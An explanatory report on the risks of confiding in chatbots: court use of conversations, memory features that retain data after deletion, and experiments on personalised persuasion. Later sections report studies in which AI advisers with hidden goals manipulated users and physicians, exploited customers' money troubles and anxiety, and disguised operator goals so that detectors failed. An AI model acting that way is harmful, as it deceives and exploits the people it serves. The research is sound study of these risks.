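People may read a chatbot conversation later, even though usually no human is following it as the user types. AI companies have staff or contractors read some conversations to check for abuse or improve their products, and Google has warned Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a human reviewer to see. Outsiders have no good way to find out how often people review conversations. Companies have also reported some users, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court*, which quotes a Washington Post investigation.

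The Post's reporters found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations. Investigators or opponents probably obtained such conversations in more cases, because neither police nor the parties to a lawsuit have to present everything they collect. Some of the people whose conversations were cited had done nothing wrong. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenage boy who asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His question ended up in court filings.

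The best-known American ruling on the subject is *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to outline his defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. When FBI agents arrested him, they searched his home and seized material that included about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents fell under attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients out of court.

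Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, rejected the argument. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner had not used it at his lawyers' direction. He also held that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collects what they type, uses it for training and may disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. A separate protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit did not apply either, because Heppner had made the documents on his own initiative.

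Part of Rakoff's reasoning also applies to people who confide in a chatbot for reasons other than a criminal defence. He wrote, quoting a law professor, that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who has duties to the client. American federal courts protect what patients tell a licensed psychotherapist. Under Rakoff's reasoning, the same words typed to a chatbot would probably go unprotected because no human is involved, even though the absence of a human makes people more willing to confide.

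This is one trial judge's opinion, and other courts may disagree. In the same month, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result for someone who had used ChatGPT while representing themselves in a civil case. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers*, the two decisions together protect, at most, people without lawyers. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that Rakoff left open whether a different company's privacy policy would have changed the outcome. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the Heppner ruling flawed and worry that it will keep people from using AI for legal help. But the dispute is about legal preparation, so even the Michigan decision would not clearly help someone whose spouse's lawyer demands their chatbot conversations about the marriage.

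Deleting a conversation may not keep it out of a lawsuit. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) reported that in May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to retain all ChatGPT users' queries as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order overrode OpenAI's privacy policies, so for several months conversations that users had deleted could remain in storage. OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations ended that September. In January 2026 a court in the same litigation found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily gave to OpenAI and that it keeps in the normal course of business. Rakoff relied on that finding a month later.

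The users' conversations became relevant in the copyright case because a newspaper was suing the company that held them. The users were not parties to the case or accused of anything, and no one asking for advice about a divorce could reasonably be expected to foresee that risk.

### How memory builds a profile

Trackers and courts expose conversations to outsiders, while a memory feature keeps facts about users available to the chatbot itself. Memory allows more direct influence over users, because the chatbot giving the advice can use those facts.

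A language model does not remember a user from one conversation to the next. In the version of ChatGPT that researchers have studied most, the model could use a separate tool during a conversation to save a short note, such as "User likes Nirvana." The product supplied these notes to the model in later conversations. Users could ask the model to remember something, but it could also save a note without being asked.

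*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them to the study. Fifteen had no saved notes. The study's widely repeated findings are that ChatGPT created 96% of the notes on its own initiative, 28% contained personal data and 52% contained psychological insights.

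The 96% are notes that the user had not explicitly asked ChatGPT to save. The researchers searched the message before each note for words like "remember" or "store", and found them in only 84 cases. Some of the other users may have been happy for ChatGPT to save the information, and OpenAI's documentation said that it might. But few of them had decided at that moment to have something saved permanently.

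The other two figures need more caution. GPT-4o, a language model, labelled the notes. When two researchers checked 100 notes for personal data, their labels matched the model's only 74% of the time on average, so the 28% is a rough estimate. The psychological labels were more reliable, with 93% agreement, but the category is very broad. It includes preferences, plans and gaps in knowledge as well as emotions, so a note that someone had not known what a Gantt chart was counts as a psychological insight, as does a note that a user feels lonely despite having friends and family. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes, which is still a substantial number over years of use. The saved notes of 35% of participants contained health information, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked.

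Most of the notes were accurate. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each note with what the user had written, and it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and only 4% as unsupported. The note about Nirvana was a reasonable guess from a user's request for similar bands, but not quite what the user said.

A larger study reached nearly the same result on how often users ask ChatGPT to save a memory. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, obtained 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for such requests in several languages, allowing for spelling mistakes, and found that 95% of the saved memories had no request before them. Personal health information appeared in 21% of the conversations and 41% of the 7,051 memory records.

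Those last two figures are less alarming than they sound. The researchers counted a person's age, sex or occupation as health information if it gave context to a health question, and such details made up 62% of the health information in memory. Under their scoring, more than half of the health-related memory records posed no privacy risk. About 1.7% of all conversations disclosed a stigmatised condition, such as a mental illness or HIV, and such conditions appeared in about 1.9% of memory records.

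Zaman and Hoque's counts do not really support their further argument that memory disproportionately keeps the most sensitive material. They rated 3.6% of both conversations and memory records as high-risk, and symptoms made up a smaller share of the health information in memory than in conversations. Their argument about how memory rewords what people say is stronger. Someone asks about a cough and a fever, and the saved note records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", without the date or the reason for asking. (The researchers altered personal details in their published examples.) Similarly, a note that Dana is struggling with debt could still be there two years after she has paid it off.

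Both studies describe an older system. In 2026 OpenAI announced a new one, Dreaming, which works in the background and combines information from many conversations. It could fix some of these problems by updating old facts, or it could produce a more complete profile that is harder for users to trace to what they said.

Users can usually open a list of what a chatbot has saved and delete it, but the list may be incomplete. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, invented two people with 83 personal attributes and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They then checked each product's memory list and questioned the chatbot about every attribute. ChatGPT had retained 67 of the 83 attributes from ordinary conversations, but its list showed only 33 of them. Claude retained the fewest, 26, and its list showed 21. In these tests, Gemini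 and Copilot showed the user no saved attributes.

The researchers then deleted everything they could and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the correct answer to 27% of direct questions, Copilot to 24% and Replika to 13%. Claude did so for fewer than 1% and Gemini for none, though both revealed a little under other kinds of questioning. Jarin and colleagues had chosen unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. The test used only two invented people, so the percentages could easily change if it were repeated, and companies often alter these features. But the finding that deleting a memory does not reliably remove it matters to someone who regrets what they confided.

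A chatbot can work out personal facts during a single conversation, even with memory turned off. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people from 240 American health survey profiles, each in a mental health chat. They instructed the model to treat personal information as private by default. Another model then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 facts, including age, education, occupation and use of medication. It could recover 33% to 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right about three quarters of the time. Longer conversations and more distressed users did not reveal noticeably more.

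Real people might reveal less than a model that has been given their whole profile, or reveal different things. But the researchers found that the simulated users disclosed about as much overall as clients in real counselling transcripts. If that holds for ordinary users, someone who carefully leaves out their name, age and job may still tell the chatbot a fair amount about their age and job. Any chatbot operator can make this kind of inference without a stored profile, even if someone confides in the chatbot for only one evening.

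## Does knowing a person make a chatbot more persuasive?

In experiments, chatbots that had personal information about people ranged from modestly more persuasive to less persuasive than chatbots that didn't. These results don't consistently support the usual assumption behind warnings about confiding in chatbots, that personal information gives whoever holds it real leverage over the person. The assumption is plausible, since good salespeople and con artists both study their customers. Most of the experiments used fairly bland facts and political questions, so they are better evidence about campaign messages than about secrets.

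### The debate experiment and its correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personalisation makes a chatbot more persuasive. In the study, 900 Americans each debated one question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, for about ten minutes. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

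GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with human opponents who had no personal information (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). But this comparison mixes the effect of the information with the effect of arguing against GPT-4 instead of a human. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the six facts.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as statistically significant too, but it was no longer significant after a September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the six facts raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase.

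If GPT-4 debated 100 pairs of similar people, had the six facts about only one person in each pair, and never persuaded both equally, the person it had facts about would be persuaded more in about 60 pairs, compared with 50 if the facts made no difference. But the interval runs from 49 pairs to 69, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a considerable advantage from none.

### Political persuasion with 77,000 people

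*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger and more precise study. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

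Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the arguments. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party. In the third, they trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, using all of this information. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

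Personalisation therefore probably has a real but small effect. A typical conversation moved people by about nine points, and personalisation would add another 0.43. Across 100 people, that adds up to 43 points, which is like one more person changing from opposition to support.

Other changes made more difference than personalisation. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, about eight times the effect of personalisation. These gains came with lower accuracy. When the more persuasive GPT-4o was told to use facts, checkers rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

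### When personal references backfire

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested a non-political decision on which nobody had an existing opinion. They asked 407 people in the UK whether an invented city should approve a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants first read the experts' recommendation, then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4 that was instructed to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks.

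The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but the researchers varied its tone and its use of personal context. The warm version greeted people, praised their questions and added emojis. The personalised version explained its points using the participant's job, field of study or hobbies.

The neutral assistant without personal context was the most persuasive. Adding personal context alone made it about seven points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts, on a scale of 0 to 100, and adding warmth alone had a similar effect. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. Neither feature detectably changed people's trust in the assistant or their final decision. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. The study had no group without an assistant, so some of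 them might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the assistant seems to have influenced many people even without personal context.

The personalisation in this experiment was rather clumsy. The assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background, so it might have explained flood barriers to a nurse in terms of a hospital ward. These answers were also about 21 words longer. Once Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the disadvantages of context and warmth were no longer significant. It seems safer to conclude that irrelevant personal references don't help than that they do harm.

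A chatbot that misjudges a person may be less persuasive than one that knows nothing about them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised donation appeals did better than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals written for the wrong sort of recipient consistently did worse. A pitch based on an outdated note about Dana's debts might therefore put her off.

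### Studies that used memories or momentary feelings

The closest test of whether confided information makes a chatbot more persuasive is a Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and neither in a control group.

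Most of the differences were close to zero. Participants felt no closer to the personalised chatbots, and they did not accept more of the impossible suggestions in a final task about unusual uses for a household object. Those whose chatbot had memory did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions and disclosed slightly more personal details per conversation (3.3 on average, compared with 3.0). Both results are tentative, because the researchers did not plan these analyses in advance and the difference in disclosure narrowly missed statistical significance.

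After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. This cannot explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions on how to personalise may have caused the difference.

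These chatbots were also meant to help, not to sell a product or push a decision. The study therefore tested whether memory makes people more receptive in general, but not whether someone could use those memories to achieve a particular aim.

A longer trial also found little effect from memory. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Access to past conversations did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful. Reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice, was 2.7 points out of 100 higher when the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship. It was 8.6 points higher when people discussed personal matters instead of politics, though part of that difference is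 to be expected because a conversation about policy offers little advice to act on. The results still suggest that the subject and manner of a conversation may matter more than what the chatbot remembers.

Knowing how a person currently feels might help a chatbot persuade them more than a profile would. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against opinions held by 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets. In half of the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, at first without the person's knowledge. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it. However, the model with the data was also instructed to judge the person's state and adapt its tone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the instructions. The sample was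 also very small. If the result holds up, it would matter to people who confide in chatbots, because they often describe how they feel, which a chatbot can read without sensors.

| Study | Participants | Task | What the chatbot had | Effect of having it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | 900 | Debates on social and political issues | Six demographic facts | Odds of greater agreement up 49% (−3% to +128%) |
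| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Political conversations | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics | +0.43 points out of 100 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Advice on an invented flood budget | Work or study, hobbies | −7 points out of 100 in a neutral tone (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five days of relationship advice | Summaries of earlier conversations | Suggestions accepted: +0.12 impossible (−0.27 to 0.51), +0.48 plausible (0.06 to 0.90) |
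| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Arguments against people's own opinions | Heart rate and pupil size | +0.57 points on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07) |

The intervals for Yazan and Akbulut's teams are approximate conversions of their published figures.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how persuasive the chatbot was without personalisation. In the debates, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and without personal information it did not clearly outperform human opponents, which left plenty of room for improvement. The chatbots in the British experiments could present many facts over several turns, so there was less for personalisation to improve.

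A missing comparison group can also make personalisation look more effective than it is. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2025 project by Hause Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In its first three experiments, every chatbot tailored its answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

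The kind of information probably matters as well. Knowing that someone is 45 and employed gives little idea of what would change their mind. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz have argued that tailoring a message to a trait only works if the person cares about that trait, and that personality or moral values should work better than demographics. Their experiments partly support this. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones, across studies with 1,788 participants. Some of those studies asked people how persuasive a message seemed, which is easier to change than their behavior.

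Most of the experiments also involved a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. The two that lasted longer used chatbots without a hidden agenda, so it remains unknown whether a chatbot deliberately trying to persuade someone would be more effective after that person had confided in it for months.

### What models do when they know about a weakness

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined which tactics a model used to persuade, whereas the experiments with human participants measured whether people changed their minds. In its test, PersuSafety, one model was given a goal and tried to persuade a second model that played a person. In some runs, the persuading model also received a description of the simulated person's vulnerabilities, such as anxiety, gullibility or fear of conflict.

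When given that description, the models used more unethical tactics, even when the goal was harmless. A judge scored each tactic from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). On harmless goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. A small Llama model's score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07. Claude had refused most of the openly unethical tasks, so a model's refusal of unethical requests did not predict how it would behave when pursuing an acceptable goal.

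GPT-4o simulated the users in these conversations and may give in for different reasons than a person would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the conversations, including its own, although human checkers agreed with about 93% of its assessments. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Giving a model a goal along with a list of someone's weaknesses may also prompt it to use the list.

That last possibility is worrying because a real product could create the same situation by accident. An operator could give the chatbot an ordinary sales target and its saved notes about a user without asking it to manipulate anyone. PersuSafety cannot show whether the resulting tactics would work on people.

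### The sceptical case

Strong evidence suggests that, on political questions, a general argument works about as well as one fitted to the person. The largest experiment found that personalisation added less than half a point on average, even when the model had people's own reasons for their views. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from two further experiments. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the messages in those experiments shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither personalised messages nor interactive chats did better than a single generic message. The corrected debate experiment no longer provides clear evidence that personalisation helps.

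A good explanation for these results is that tailoring an argument helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and on many policy questions they may respond to much the same ones. A striking figure about hospital waiting times might persuade a young tenant and a retired homeowner by similar amounts. If so, an operator who wanted political influence would do better to spend money on a more persuasive model than on collecting secrets, and stricter privacy rules would do little to reduce that influence.

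There is also some evidence outside politics against the claim that chatbots become dramatically more persuasive by learning about their users. Personal context did not make a chatbot more persuasive about the flood budget, and five days of memories made little difference to how people responded to relationship advice.

### Why this does not settle the question for someone who confides

Unlike most political arguments, personal decisions depend on personal facts. A case for lower taxes can be the same for everyone, but whether Dana should take out a loan depends on what she owes and earns. To be convincing, advice has to use those facts, whether or not it is honest. People may also hold their views on purchases less firmly than their politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, more than half of participants chose a sponsored product even after a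 warning that the chatbot would promote some products.

The experiments also fixed in advance what the chatbot would argue for. Outside a laboratory, someone with access to what people confide could use it to decide whom to approach, what to offer and when. A lender, for example, would gain much more from knowing which people are in debt and when they feel unable to face another bill than from rewording a loan offer for people without debts. None of these experiments measured how much such knowledge helps, so a small benefit from tailoring the wording does not mean that personal information is of little use.

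A chatbot can also use a person's fear or dependency to influence them without making an argument. Suppose a user has said that they dread being alone, and the chatbot later warns that their friends will tire of them unless they follow its advice. The warning gives the user no reason they could assess, and it would have little effect on someone without that fear. Six demographic facts, or an explanation of someone's views on immigration, do not give a chatbot a fear or dependency to exploit in this way.

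Researchers have good ethical reasons not to test directly whether intimate information makes a chatbot more persuasive. Wei and colleagues kept to everyday opinions and avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety. Yazan and colleagues chose an invented city partly so that no real decisions were at stake. An experiment that used participants' actual fears to sell them loans would be unlikely to get approval. The lack of evidence for an effect is therefore only weak evidence against one, but it is no reason to assume that the effect is large.

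Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. The average effect of 0.43 points in the political experiments would be the same if personalisation had moved one person in 100 by 43 points and had no effect on the rest. That seems unlikely for opinions about policy, but it is easier to imagine for advice about debt or loneliness, because only some people have the weakness that a tailored message would exploit.

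## Experiments with chatbots that advise while hiding a goal

In most experiments on persuasion, the chatbot argued for one side, so participants could tell that it was trying to change their minds. But people who ask a chatbot for advice usually assume that it is neutral. In experiments where the chatbot had a hidden goal, it moved people towards worse choices, often by a wide margin, and few participants said they had noticed. These results are much clearer than those on personalisation. Their main weakness is that the decisions were hypothetical or made in a laboratory exercise.

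### A trial with three kinds of adviser

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 adults to one of three chatbot advisers. About half of the participants worked through three shopping decisions (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a site for buying clothes), and the rest worked through three emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

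The researchers wrote the problem and four possible answers, one of which was clearly best. The bad purchases were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, one that cost more than the buyer could afford, and one with a low price but an ongoing subscription. The bad responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting without reflection, and blaming oneself. Participants rated each option out of 10 before and after exchanging about ten messages with the adviser.

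All three advisers ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a short personality test. Only their instructions differed:

- The neutral adviser had instructions to give unbiased help in the user's interest.
- The adviser with a hidden goal had instructions to steer the user towards one particular harmful option. It earned 100 points for succeeding, 50 for getting the user to choose another harmful option and none for the best one. Before each reply, it had to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses.
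- The third adviser had the same goal, points and reasoning, plus a list of eleven manipulative tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt trips.

| Decision and adviser | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned signs of hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: neutral | 28% | 32% | 98% | 0% |
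| Purchases: hidden goal | 61% | 5% | 87% | 13% |
| Purchases: hidden goal and tactics | 60% | 4% | 79% | 29% |
| Emotional problems: neutral | 13% | 28% | 87% | 3% |
| Emotional problems: hidden goal | 42% | 12% | 86% | 8% |
| Emotional problems: hidden goal and tactics | 41% | 13% | 76% | 10% |

The first two columns are shares of decisions and the last two are shares of participants. Moving to a harmful option includes switching from one harmful option to another, so not all of these people had started with the best answer. The share of decisions that ended with a harmful option in first place may be a more useful measure. For purchases, it was 52% with the neutral adviser and 85% with the one that had a hidden goal. For emotional problems, it was 34% and 63%. About half of the purchase decisions ended with a harmful option in first place even with honest advice, which suggests that the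 shopping problems were hard or that the neutral adviser was not very good at them.

In the emotional problems, the harm came partly from people not getting help they would otherwise have had. With the neutral adviser, the average rating of the best response rose by one point. When the adviser had a hidden goal, that rating barely changed, while the rating of the response the adviser was promoting rose by 1.4 points. People in that group may not have felt that the chatbot had talked them out of anything.

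A version of the study appeared in a leading scientific journal in September 2026. It reports shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The gaps in the earlier version are about 33 and 30 points. The size of the emotional effect therefore seems to depend on how it is counted, but the effect is substantial for both kinds of decision in both versions.

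### Why the extra tactics added so little

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm, even without expertise in psychology. That is probably right, but even the simpler adviser had a scoring system, a personality profile and instructions to think about the user's weaknesses before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o had presumably learned about flattery and false urgency in training, so a list of tactics would have added little. The trial compares a model that had a list of ways to manipulate people with one that had to work them out itself. It does not test whether a bare mention of a sponsor would have the same effect.

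The adviser with the list also mostly used gentle tactics. In 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases, it made the harmful option sound pleasant. Guilt trips and false urgency each appeared in no more than about 5% of replies. An adviser without the list could easily have used much the same approach. The tactics may even have made the adviser's influence easier to notice. Among the people it advised on purchases, 29% mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13% for the simpler adviser, though the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

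Each group had only about 40 people, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between the two manipulative advisers. It also provides only weak evidence about who is most at risk. The researchers report that people with lower self-esteem made worse purchases, which would be worrying if it were true of people who confide in chatbots, but this result could be due to chance. They tested 27 factors in each of the two kinds of decision, and only two of the 54 results were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three.

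### Would real decisions turn out differently?

The purchases and the quarrels with friends in the trial were hypothetical. The products had no brand names and participants could not look them up in any shop, so the adviser was nearly their only source of information. People might have been more careful with a real purchase. But the trial excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, and someone who asks for help during a crisis may be less able to check the advice than a paid volunteer.

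An experiment with doctors suggests that knowing the subject offers little protection against manipulation. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues had 225 physicians from 42 countries make decisions about anonymised cases in neurocritical care, a field in which they all worked. Each physician used the same model twice, once when it was instructed to steer them towards the correct options and once when it was instructed to steer them towards harmful ones. Of their decisions, 2% were harmful under the first instructions and 49% under the second, and more experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. The exercises involved no live patients, but the physicians could weigh the advice against professional knowledge, which most people asking about a debt or a break-up lack.

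Commercial goals have similar effects. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,700 people. The share who chose the better of two investment funds fell from 64% to 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

All of these experiments measured choices during or right after the conversation. Some people would presumably change their minds about a bad purchase overnight, but changing their minds would help less with decisions that take effect at once, such as signing a loan agreement or sending an angry message.

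### Belief change in everyday conversations

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each picked an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. One question was what to do about feeling lonely and having no one to talk to.

The experiment had six groups. In two, the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on it or selling them something. In another two its hidden goal was benevolent, and in the last two it had none. In one group of each pair, the chatbot also received a detailed profile of the participant's background, personality and values. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the question about loneliness, the statement was that AI can provide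 emotional or mental health support.

Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction across all six groups. Some of those groups had a chatbot with no goal, so the figure does not measure the effect of a hidden goal. Some of the change is probably noise, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. A smaller repeat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people gave almost the same figure, which is ambiguous for the same reasons.

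The better evidence of steering is that people whose chatbot had a harmful goal had twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. If 30 in 100 people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise that to about 46. This is a meaningful effect for a conversation of a few minutes, but it is less clear whether it did any harm. Someone who comes to agree that AI can provide emotional support has not necessarily been misled, and the researchers did not check whether the new beliefs lasted or changed anyone's behaviour.

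Shen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how much each person's belief would change. They gave four models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating. The predictions had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best model was wrong by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 15.7 points for predicting that nobody would change. Two of the four models did worse than this baseline. Adding the person's profile made a noticeable difference for only one model. An operator could perhaps use such predictions to find the more persuadable users in a large group, but they are not very useful for forecasting how an individual will react.

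### Few people notice

In the trial with three advisers, Sabour and colleagues asked participants for their general impressions and counted how many mentioned an ulterior motive. The figures of 8% to 29% are probably too low, because the researchers did not ask about motives directly and some people may have had doubts they did not think worth writing down. But most participants described the manipulative advisers as helpful. Suspicion was less common in the emotional problems than in the purchases, perhaps because people expect salesmanship when they shop but not when they ask how to make up with a friend.

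The physicians noticed even less. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision while using the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the whole experiment suspected systematic steering.

A chatbot can have this kind of influence without saying anything false. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experienced data analysts an AI assistant that secretly leaned towards one of two defensible methods at each stage of a task and made an honest case for it. The analysts chose the method it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the assistant's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the assistant. More than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the assistant's. Each piece of advice was reasonable, so even a more alert analyst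 would not have noticed the lean without comparing what the assistant told different people.

### How models use what a customer reveals

A much larger study made that comparison, although no people took part as customers. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) first asked each of 15 models to choose between two options in hundreds of everyday situations. They then instructed each model to act as a company's chat assistant and get the customer to choose the option it had not chosen itself. Any increase in support for that option must therefore have come from the instructions.

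In each message, the customer mentioned being either very anxious, short of money, unfamiliar with the subject or without anyone to talk to. Each message had a matching version in which the customer said the opposite. In one case, a customer with very little money asked an airline's chatbot whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When the model had no goal, it recommended the refund all 20 times. When it was instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

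Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the operator's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. Among the nine models that anyone can download, a single sentence stating the goal raised the share of replies pushing the operator's option from 14% to 54%. The goal also made these models more likely to use a customer's situation as leverage. This increase was 10 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who were not, and 7 points larger for anxious customers. Having nobody to talk to made no difference overall, but when models did exploit it, they most often offered themselves as the one the customer could rely on.

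The exceptions show that models do not have to behave this way. GPT-6.1-sol, the newest OpenAI model in the test, pushed the operator's option in at most about 2% of replies. Gemini 3.6 Flash pushed it in 88%, and in one example it told an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home. People who confide in a company's chatbot usually do not know which model it runs on.

Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote in a single reply, not whether anyone would have followed the advice. *CogManip*, by Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), uses four-turn conversations, but GPT-4o plays the user. It tests 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, each with a main objective shown only to the assistant. When the user was looking for emotional support, the assistants relied more on flattery and on encouraging dependence than in other situations.

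Yue and colleagues report that more manipulative assistants left the user with much less independent judgement (a correlation of −0.89). This is little evidence about people, because GPT-4o played the user, scored the manipulation and scored how well the user resisted it. A judge that has just rated an assistant as highly manipulative may well rate the user as more manipulated, whatever happened in the conversation. The benchmark is more useful for comparing how models behave than for estimating how much harm they would do.

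### Can software detect a hidden goal?

If users rarely notice steering, software might detect it for them, but checking a conversation for manipulative language does not seem to show how much the conversation influenced the user. Shen and colleagues applied several existing tests for manipulation to their 1,035 conversations, and nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. This may be partly because the researchers counted changes in any direction, including away from what the chatbot was promoting.

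Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to answer two narrower questions: whether a reply exploits something the customer disclosed, and whether a push towards an option comes from an operator's goal or the model's own preference. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random example of what it is meant to detect higher than a random example of something else. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

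The detectors for the second question were trained on replies from models that had a goal but no instruction to disguise it, and they scored 94.9% on new replies of the same kind. When the researchers also told the models to conceal the goal and sound impartial, the score fell to 61.2%, and to 53.3% for commercial models absent from the training data. Two human annotators judged 50 of these disguised replies and got 56% and 66% right.

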